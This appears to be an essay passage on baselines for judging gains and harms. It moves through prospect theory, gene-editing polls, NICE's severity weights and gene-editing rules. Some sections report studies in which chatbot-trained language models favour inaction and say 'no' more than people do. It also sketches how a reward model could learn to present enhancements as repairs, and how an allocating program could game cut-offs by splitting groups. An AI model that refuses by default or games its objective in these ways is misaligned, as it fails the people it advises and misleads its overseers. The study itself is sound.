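The tools that agents use keep part of the original approach. To price an agent's risks, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for certain external things, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and immediately reverse the change. A contract specifies which things count, such as bank ledgers, databases and messages to third parties, and can also specify what doing nothing means. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, uses a much simpler method. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that a tool's provider can label it read-only or destructive, but that the protocol treats the labels as advisory.

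## How people and language models use baselines

The designer of an impact measure has to choose a baseline. Most people also judge results against a baseline, often without noticing. Because developers train language models on people's judgements, a baseline that nobody chose can end up in a model's objective.

### Value measured from a reference point

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979. Liu and colleagues give its usual value function:

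v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at or above z₀, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀.

Here z is the result and z₀ is the reference point. For most people α is below 1, so each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The number λ is above 1, so losses count for more than equal gains. The half-weight rule for hearing devices is this function with α = 1 and λ = 2, apart from a change of scale.

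Liu and colleagues imagine a gamble that pays $100 with a probability of 80% and otherwise loses $100. Its expected value is $60, but most people would give it up for much less. With α at 1 and λ at 2, someone who compares the results with the money she has now would accept $40 instead, because 0.8 × 100 − 2 × 0.2 × 100 = 40. If she has already written off $100 and compares the results with what she would have left, neither result is a loss, and she would want $60.

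The reversal in the disease experiment described earlier depends on the curve, set by α, and not on the extra weight of losses, λ. The gamble was a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people. If α is 0.5, saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or 14.1, while the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2. Measured as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20λ and the gamble is worth −16.3λ, so the gamble looks better. If α is 1, the two programmes tie under both descriptions, whatever the value of λ. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people use a reference point and that wording can move it, but not evidence of loss aversion.

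Later studies found both effects again, but they were smaller than first reported. The Many Labs project repeated the disease experiment in dozens of samples and found the same reversal. A 2024 meta-analysis by the economist Alexander Brown and his co-authors puts average loss aversion close to 2, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25.

People may also dislike losses because they compare their result with what the other option would have paid. Koch and colleagues use a formula for regret based on this comparison. At a setting that fits Kahneman and Tversky's lottery choices, falling $1,000 short of the other option lowers a person's utility about twenty times as much as beating it by $1,000 raises it. The formula does not include what the person had before. People's choices between lotteries can therefore show that they use a baseline without showing which one.

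### Disease, risk and intelligence in opinion polls

In April and May 2018, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 2,537 US adults about editing the genes of unborn babies. It asked separately about treatment, prevention and enhancement. The first two figures below come from Lab Manager's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* and the third from Courthouse News.

| Purpose of the edit | Share who accept it |
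|---|---|
| Treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth | 72% |
| Lower the baby's risk of serious disease over a lifetime | 60% |
| Make the baby more intelligent | 19% |

Support for prevention is 12 points lower than support for treatment and 41 points higher than support for enhancement. Opinion on prevention varies between groups. Among highly religious Americans, 46% were in favour and 53% against, according to The Catholic Spirit's *Pew*.

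The ranking does not show which baseline people had in mind. The edit that Pew calls treatment would keep a child from ever having the disease, so on the definitions used here it is closer to prevention. The two disease questions differ mainly in how early and how certainly the illness would occur. Someone who multiplied the size of each benefit by its probability could rank them the same way without using a norm. The intelligence question differs from the disease questions in the trait as well as the baseline. A better test would include a question about raising the intelligence of a child who would otherwise be far below normal.

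The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Poll shows Americans support gene editing for health reasons only* reports a similar result from another poll. A month after the first gene-edited babies were announced, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that most Americans would accept edits to protect babies against disease but not to make them smarter, faster or taller.

Pew's 2018 survey and its most recent one asked different questions about editing a baby's genes to reduce a serious health risk, so the apparently lower support in the later survey does not show that support for prevention fell. In 2018, Pew asked whether such editing was an appropriate use of medical technology. Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes* (2022) reports a division over how it would affect society. A person can think an edit is appropriate for one baby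 and still worry about what happens when everyone uses it.

Answers also depend on how specific the question is. Pew surveyed people in 20 countries between October 2019 and March 2020. A median of 63% called gene editing a misuse of technology, according to ISAAA's *Biotech Research Perceived With Caution Globally* (2020). Yet Pew Research Center's *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (2020) found majorities in favour of editing babies' genes to treat serious disease. The Center for Genetics and Society criticised the survey in *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies* and warned against confusion about what people will accept. When the question is general, people have to imagine a purpose, and many may imagine enhancement.

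### The same drug for a patient and a healthy person

Experiments can keep the intervention the same and change only who uses it. In *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, Martín, Rueda and colleagues wrote six pairs of stories about drugs and procedures that improve memory, attention, mood, muscle, height or facial symmetry. In one story of each pair, a patient with a disorder used the intervention to reach typical function. In the other, a healthy person used it to go beyond that level. For example, a drug described as completely safe could help either people with sleep disorders or a 44-year-old researcher who wanted a promotion. Each participant read one story.

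Participants rated both the person's choice and a government's approval of the drug on scales from 0 to 10. Among 347 Spanish adults, treatment averaged 7.80 and enhancement 5.81. Among 501 Spanish speakers recruited online, the averages were 8.35 and 6.91. Enhancement averaged above the midpoint in both experiments, so people generally approved of it, though less than of treatment. In the first experiment, the gap was widest for attention pills and narrowest for height, the trait in the case of the two short boys.

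The result agrees with an earlier experiment on 2,776 people in Canada and the United States. Each read about someone taking a pill to improve one of twelve mental or social traits, such as working memory or empathy. The person taking the pill either had a slight deficit, too mild for a diagnosis, or was already normal. Participants felt more comfortable with the pill when it brought someone up to the norm than when it took someone above it. A diagnosis cannot explain this difference, because neither person had one.

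But the participants also thought that the pill did more for a person's success in life when it brought her up to the norm, so they may have preferred the larger benefit. As in the comparison between Ana and Ben, a norm baseline and diminishing marginal utility predict the same preference. A study could separate the two explanations by using stories in which the person above the norm gains more.

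Neither experiment separates the norm from a person's history, but other research suggests that history matters too. People find a cognitive drug's side effects more tolerable when the drug restores an ability than when it enhances one, even if the ability stays within the normal range in both cases. Since the norm is the same in both cases, people seem to be using a prior-state baseline. This gives some support to the guess that many people would treat Dan before Ben.

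These experiments provide little evidence about prevention. Martín and colleagues asked participants to classify each use as either improving a healthy person or preventing or treating illness. Because prevention and treatment shared a category, the answers cannot show whether people would have separated them.

### When an enhancement becomes common

Martín and colleagues also tested whether people object less to an enhancement that many others use. In the first experiment, they varied the share of potential users who could get the intervention, which made no clear difference to approval. In the second, they varied the share who used it, from 10–20% to 80–90%. Approval of enhancement rose as use became more common, while approval of treatment did not change. The effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.16, and most of the rise seems to occur before half of the group uses the enhancement.

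The researchers suggest that an enhancement may seem fairer if everyone has it, or safer if many people have tried it. The second explanation is less convincing because readers were told that the interventions were safe, though they may not have believed it. The norm may also have shifted, as it would if treatments like Eva's became common, so that taking the attention drug seemed like catching up.

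On any of these explanations, people's approval changed although the drug and its effect on the user stayed the same. Martín and colleagues compare this with coffee, which an Ottoman sultan banned in the seventeenth century and few people now object to. Perhaps the objection to coffee was always a mistake, or perhaps familiarity can weaken good objections as well as bad ones. Approval data cannot distinguish these possibilities. They can show that people use a norm and that common practice affects their judgements, but not whether people are right to use that norm or whether it is a mere bias, as some of the philosophers discussed earlier suspect.

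### Wording and the self

People also care which trait a drug would change. In four studies reported in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008), young, healthy people were much more reluctant to take drugs to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Both kinds of drug would count as enhancements against a norm baseline, so that baseline alone does not explain the difference.

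People preferred to change less fundamental traits when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enhancing their fundamental self. When the slogan presented the drug as enabling that self instead, they became more interested in changing a fundamental trait, and the preference disappeared. Similarly, people show more interest in a cognitive drug advertised as helping them reach their potential than in one advertised as increasing it. One explanation is that words such as "enabling" and "reach" suggest a higher baseline. If a shy man's real self is sociable, a drug that makes him sociable restores him to that baseline, even if he has never behaved that way before.

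Riis and colleagues also found that people's moral views of an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. A developer may therefore get different answers by asking people which advice is morally acceptable than by asking which advice they would follow.

### Inaction in language models' advice

Most experiments on language models have instead compared acting with doing nothing. Omission bias is a preference for inaction even when acting would have equally good or better results. An agent with this bias behaves much like one that maximizes harm-penalized utility with inaction as the default.

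*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In 13 dilemmas, costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules, as when someone must decide whether to report wrongdoing. The models usually endorsed inaction in these dilemmas, and more than people did. In the other nine, self-interest conflicted with the common good, and the models were more altruistic than people.

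A model can seem to favour inaction because it tends to answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it instead of helping. Someone who answers "no" to both recommends staying on the call in the first version and leaving it in the second.

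Asking both versions of the question lets researchers measure a bias toward answering "no" separately from a bias toward inaction. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether to act, and 60% of the time when asked whether to refrain. It says "no" in 70% of all answers, 20 points more than an even split. It recommends inaction in 80% of its answers to the first version and 40% of its answers to the second. The average is 60%, so its omission bias is 10 points. The first version alone would have suggested an omission bias of 30 points.

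Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies when they reworded the dilemmas in a second study, which included 474 people, so the omission bias is unlikely to have been only an effect of wording. They found both again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, which they gave to the models and 491 people. Most models did change their advice with the wording because they leaned towards "no", a bias that people did not share. Companies have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may behave differently.

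Other studies give more reason to distrust a single wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' judgements. They conclude that earlier claims about those judgements cannot stand. *Do No Harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a change closer to the one in the disease experiment. Two versions of the Llama model gave very different answers when a dilemma about harming one person to save many was reworded as one about letting many die to avoid harming one. The first wording draws attention to the harm done by acting, and the second to the loss that follows from doing nothing. *A moral Turing test* reports that two older models, both versions of GPT-3.5, reproduced the human tendency to accept sacrificing someone more readily when it doesn't require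 pushing him personally.

None of these experiments tests whether models treat someone below the norm differently from someone above it, so the results concern the inaction baseline. A model could show a strong omission bias without distinguishing prevention from enhancement. For example, it might be as reluctant to recommend the hearing device for Ana as for Ben.

### Training on people's judgements

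Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but neither appeared in the version that had only learned to predict text or in Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases came from chatbot training rather than from the original text or from learning how people choose. But chatbot training may involve safety rules and written examples as well as ratings, so the comparison does not show which part was responsible.

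Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases. In the roommate example, a rater who sees only one of the two questions may find "no" sensible. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the answers to both questions.

Ordinary measures of accuracy can favour a reward model that learns an inconsistency, even when the inconsistency comes from the raters. Suppose developers show raters the two disease programmes, using each wording half the time, and the raters choose as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices scores the certain programme 0.94 above the gamble when the prompt describes the outcomes as lives saved, and 1.27 below it when the prompt describes them as deaths. A reward model whose scores depend only on the outcomes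 must give the same difference for both wordings. The best-fitting difference is −0.12, which predicts that 47% of raters will choose the certain programme under either wording. This model is consistent, but it predicts the raters' choices less accurately than the first.

Liu and colleagues train language models with methods that build in people's tendency to exaggerate the chance of extreme outcomes. In one example, a person treats a 20% chance of winning $100 as if it were 30%. They assume that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's answers the same way they misjudge the probabilities of money prizes. Their methods performed well on tests of instruction following and mathematical reasoning, but such tests do not establish whether a model should exaggerate these chances when it advises someone about an operation.

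Removing everything that looks like a bias could also be a mistake. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, warn against equating less bias with better decisions. If developers trained a model to ignore people's starting points, it might stop changing its advice when a question is reworded, but it would also stop putting repair before enhancement. Many raters might still support that priority after careful thought.

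A developer can check which of the two a reward model has learned by varying the person and the wording separately. Each prompt in the table gives the person's hearing scores, and each answer recommends the device either because it "adds 30 points" or because it "lets you hear as you should". The reward scores are invented, with an extra point for someone below the norm, for the second wording, or for both.

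| Person and wording | Learned only the line | Learned only the framing effect | Learned both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, "adds 30 points" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana, "lets you hear as you should" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben, "adds 30 points" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, "lets you hear as you should" | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Diminishing marginal utility could also explain a higher score for Ana, so the developer would need to repeat the test with gains of different sizes. In the last column, Ben's enhancement under the second wording has the same score as Ana's repair under the plain wording. A language model trained on those scores could learn to describe enhancements as repairs.

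## How institutions that optimize handle the line

A health service with a fixed budget has to compare treatments for different illnesses, so it needs a common measure of what each one achieves. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses such a measure to decide which new medicines the National Health Service must pay for, and it comes closer than most institutions to maximizing a number. Regulators of gene editing have no such number and instead ask what an edit is for.

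### A unit that stops at full health

The measure is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality. Full health scores 1, death scores 0, and a few very bad states score below 0. The quality scores come from a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. As ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* explains, researchers convert the answers into a single score by asking the public to compare many states of health with perfect health. (The ABPI is the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry.)

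Adding up QALYs takes no account of who is below normal. Suppose one treatment raises a patient's quality of life from 0.3 to 0.5 for ten years, and another raises a different patient's from 0.8 to 1 for ten years. Each produces 2 QALYs. By default, NICE gives every QALY equal weight, so at the same price neither treatment has priority.

The scale does have a ceiling of 1. If people with a hearing score of 70 report no problems, the hearing device adds QALYs for Ana and Cara but not for Ben or Dan. The scale is then a kinked utility with zero slope above the kink. It excludes Ben's enhancement without any rule against enhancement, but it also gives no weight to Dan's loss.

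The ceiling limits the quality of each year but not the number of years, so a drug that let healthy people live to 120 would add QALYs for every extra year. A treatment that raised people's resistance to infection far above normal would also add QALYs by preventing illness.

The ceiling also differs from the norm for a person's age. According to *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024), an average man of 62 can expect 21.3 more years of life and 17.07 QALYs. That is about 0.80 QALYs per year, so a treatment that brought him to full health would lift him well above what is typical at his age, and the whole gain would count. Eva, whose hearing is normal for a woman of eighty, could therefore gain QALYs from a treatment that is an enhancement by the norm for her age.

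### Extra weight for severe conditions

Since January 2022, NICE has been able to give QALYs more weight when patients have a severe condition. It measures severity in two ways:

absolute shortfall = Qh − Qc

proportional shortfall = (Qh − Qc) / Qh.

Qc is the number of QALYs that patients can expect over the rest of their lives with current treatment. Qh is the number that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect. NICE discounts future QALYs in both at 3.5% a year. It uses whichever measure gives the higher weight, and puts a result exactly on a cut-off into the higher band.

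| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.85 | below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 or more |

The weight can change a decision. In April 2026, NICE raised its standard limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. Suppose a drug adds one QALY per patient and costs £40,000 more than current care. It could treat either of two groups of patients aged about forty. People of that age in the general population can expect 18 more QALYs.

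| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs with current care | 5.5 | 8 |
| Absolute shortfall | 12.5 | 10 |
| Proportional shortfall | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Weight | 1.2 | 1 |
| Cost per weighted QALY | £33,333 | £40,000 |
| Within the limit? | yes | no |

The drug does the same thing for both groups at the same price, but only group A falls far enough below the norm to get it.

The formula uses two of the baselines discussed earlier. Qh is a norm baseline, and Qc resembles the inaction baseline with ordinary care as the default policy. The formula has no prior-state baseline because, as Wailoo points out, the calculation ignores past health. Someone who has been ill since birth and someone who fell ill last week have the same shortfall if their prospects are the same.

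Qc also rises when a better drug enters routine use. Once the health service routinely uses a drug that NICE recommended because of the weight, NICE treats it as a relevant comparator for later drugs. Group A can then expect 6.5 QALYs, and its absolute shortfall falls to 11.5. A second drug that added one more QALY for another £40,000 would get no extra weight and would cost more than the limit allows. As with the stepwise inaction baseline, each improvement becomes the starting point for judging the next. This makes sense if priority should go to people who are still badly off, but which drug patients receive can then depend on which arrives first.

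### How NICE chose the cut-offs

The severity weights replaced a rule for patients near the end of life. Under the old rule, a treatment got a weight of about 1.7 if its patients had less than two years to live and it gave them at least three more months. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues explain in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that NICE chose the new cut-offs and weights to keep the average weight per decision roughly the same. The new weights would have averaged 1.116 across decisions from 2009 to 2021, and they averaged 1.125 in decisions made under the new system up to August 2024.

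NICE chose the figure of 0.85 to spread a similar amount of extra weight over more conditions without displacing more care elsewhere in the health service, not because it had found that severe illness begins there. That aim is legitimate for a public body, but it doesn't do much to justify giving nothing extra to a patient who falls just short of a cut-off. Wailoo and colleagues found one combination of lung cancer drugs that would probably have qualified for extra weight under the old rule but fell just below 0.85 under the new one, though NICE still recommended it.

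NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) recommended no change. Committees had applied a severity weight in 35% of decisions, compared with 18% under the end-of-life rule. In a sample of appraisals collected by the drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, 72% of eligible topics received no severity weight, which is not far from the 65% of decisions in NICE's own data. NICE and the drug companies disagree mostly about how many conditions should qualify.

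Surveys of the public do not settle which patients should get extra weight. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that 990 people put the start of "severe" at a proportional shortfall of about 0.5. Using that threshold would extend the extra weight to many more patients. But in a NICE public dialogue where people also learned what other care the money could buy, most participants opposed extra weight for life-extending treatment of older people with a severe condition at the end of life. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) describes a larger study of public preferences that began in January 2026, should report by the end of 2027 and could inform new weights.

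### Disputes about the norm

The norm depends on age, so the chance of a higher weight does too. A five-year-old with a serious illness could still expect more than 12.5 discounted QALYs and have an absolute shortfall above 12. From about age 62, the general population can expect fewer than 12 discounted QALYs, so absolute shortfall can hardly ever reach the cut-off. Wailoo and colleagues studied decisions from before 2022, and every one with an absolute shortfall above 18 concerned patients whose average age was under 20. Older patients usually have to qualify through the proportional measure.

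The Netherlands uses only proportional shortfall. Its limit is €20,000 per QALY, rising to €50,000 for shortfalls above 0.4 and €80,000 for those above 0.7. The example below uses invented patients to show how much this matters.

| | Patients aged 15 | Patients aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs in the general population | 23 | 7 |
| QALYs with current care | 10 | 1.4 |
| Absolute shortfall | 13 | 5.6 |
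| Proportional shortfall | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| English weight | 1.2 | 1 |
| Dutch limit per QALY | €50,000 | €80,000 |

England would favour the teenagers and the Netherlands would favour the older patients, although both countries compare patients with others their age. Agreeing on a norm baseline is therefore not enough to decide who comes first, because someone still has to judge whether losing most of a short future is worse than losing half of a long one.

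The English norm also assumes that patients would have been as healthy as the general population without their condition. NICE uses this comparison to estimate how much health the condition takes away. Wailoo notes that this exaggerates the effect of a condition that mainly affects poorer people, whose life expectancy is lower for other reasons. He thinks the error is probably acceptable, because correcting it would give patients lower priority for being poor. The general population may therefore be the fairer baseline, even though it overestimates how healthy these patients would otherwise have been.

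The norm can move when nobody's health has changed. In August 2026, NICE adopted a new set of quality scores. In Wailoo's example of patients with an average age of 62, a third of them women, the new scores raise the general population's expected total from 11.96 QALYs to 12.69. If the patients' own total stayed at 6.03, their absolute shortfall would rise from 5.93 to 6.66. But in practice the new scores change the patients' totals too, and when researchers recalculated past appraisals, the weight changed in very few of them.

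Companies have a reason to argue for a higher band, since it lets them charge more. They also supply much of the evidence. Wailoo warns that people in clinical trials are often younger and fitter than the patients doctors will treat, and a lower average age raises the general population's expected total. The conference abstract *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* (2026) reports on 18 appraisals in which companies claimed the top weight of 1.7. Committees accepted it in full in ten, reduced it to 1.2 in six and allowed it only in narrower circumstances in two. In another appraisal, a committee accepted a weight of 1.2 although the case did not meet the formal criteria. These decisions show that committees don't apply the bands mechanically. They don't prove that companies manipulate the figures, because severity can be hard to estimate.

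### A rule about purposes

Gene-editing regulators have usually defined the line in words rather than numbers. *Human Genome Editing* (2017), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, recommended that regulators not authorize clinical trials of editing for now, except to treat or prevent disease or disability. The recommendation covered both somatic editing, which affects only the person treated, and germline editing, which makes changes that descendants can inherit.

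The committee's main reason was that curing a serious disease may justify a considerable risk, but a healthy person who wants to be slightly stronger has less to gain. This argument doesn't depend on a special moral line, and it weakens as editing becomes safer. The committee expected that as the risks fell, use of the technology could extend from serious illnesses to milder ones, then to prevention and perhaps eventually to enhancement.

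The committee also described a spectrum from therapy through prevention to enhancement. An edit that lowers cholesterol would probably count as therapy for a patient with severe heart disease. It might count as prevention for a sibling with high cholesterol and other risk factors. For the patient's healthy 21-year-old child, an edit that brought the risk of heart disease below the population's average would approach enhancement. Yet the committee's recommendation divides uses into only two groups, permitted and not permitted, and places prevention in the permitted group.

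A rule about purposes is also hard to enforce after approval. American doctors may generally prescribe an approved product for other uses, so healthy people might get the muscle-building treatment in Juengst's example. The National Academies thought edited cells would be too specific for this to happen often. They also noted that Congress can forbid particular uses, as it has with human growth hormone.

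### The edited twins

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited. The girls' father had HIV and their mother did not. The team aimed to make the girls resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, the receptor gene discussed earlier. The consent form described the project as the development of an AIDS vaccine. In ethical principles published that month, the team reserved embryo editing for serious disease and ruled it out for vanity.

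The team had washed the father's sperm, a standard procedure that keeps HIV from reaching the embryo. His infection made the project look like ordinary prevention, but the edit could only protect the girls from catching the virus later in life, a risk they shared with everyone else and could reduce in simpler ways.

Whether the gene edit counts as prevention depends on what it is compared with. If the alternative is a later life with HIV, the edit would keep the girls healthy. Compared with ordinary human resistance to the virus, it would give them protection most people lack. About one in a hundred people of northern European descent inherit two copies of the natural protective variant, and it is very rare in China. The girls gained very little compared with what would probably have happened without the edit, because most people never catch HIV. The edit also exposed them to the risks of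 an untested procedure. Only one of them had changes in both copies of the gene, and none of the changes matched the natural variant.

The case could count as either prevention or enhancement because the word "prevention" sets no minimum level of risk. Almost any useful improvement to the body lowers the chance of some disease, so a rule that permits prevention without further conditions permits many enhancements. Juengst's narrower sense, phenotypic prevention, would at least require a patient with a harmful variant, and the girls had none in this gene.

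The National Academies did not rely on that one word alone to limit heritable editing. Elsewhere in the 2017 report, they restricted it to genes that cause or strongly predispose people to serious disease, and only where parents had no reasonable alternative. The twins' case fails both tests, so it shows how persuasive the general category can sound without its conditions, not how someone can defeat a careful rule by obeying it to the letter.

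In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The court did not need to decide whether he had prevented a disease or enhanced two children.

### Narrower rules and outright bans

In 2020, an international commission organised by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society set out narrower conditions for any first use of heritable editing. The disease would have to be serious and caused by a single gene. The edit would have to replace the harmful variant with a sequence common in the relevant population and known not to cause disease.

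With these conditions, a regulator doesn't have to judge an edit's purpose, because a laboratory can check whether the embryo carries the harmful variant and whether the new sequence is common. The twins' embryos meet neither condition. The second condition is a norm baseline for DNA, so it would be difficult to describe a rare advantage as a repair. But the rule also excludes edits that might prevent a lot of illness, such as giving embryos a rare variant that protects against heart disease. A regulator who wants to permit those edits has to return to the harder question of how much protection is too much.

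Most current law on heritable editing avoids that question. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine permits changes to the genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter descendants' genomes. China made implanting edited human embryos a crime in 2021, and its 2024 ethical guidelines rule out clinical research on heritable editing. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has used yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos. The organisers of a 2023 international summit concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

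Describing an enhancement as prevention doesn't get around a complete ban, because the ban forbids both. But it also forbids treating serious inherited diseases, so it gives up the distinction that the 2017 recommendation tried to preserve. For editing that affects only the patient, the European convention still relies on purpose and allows prevention. An adult who wanted an edit for resistance to HIV would raise much the same problem as the twins, though the adult, unlike the twins, could consent.

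### From institutions to programs

NICE does not simply maximize its formula, although the formula looks like an objective that someone could give to a program. Its committees hear from patients, consider evidence that the formula leaves out and sometimes depart from their own cut-offs. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence of how a program would behave if it pursued only weighted QALYs. These records also cannot show what England would have done with other weights, or whether patients would have been better off.

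Companies and scientists who want something from an institution put pressure on its baseline by describing their case as favourably as they can, but someone else decides whether to accept the description. A program that allocated treatments might choose the patient groups and comparators itself. If splitting a group in two would push one half over a cut-off, the program's objective would reward the split even if no patient gained from it. Experiments would be needed to show whether a particular program would find and use that option.
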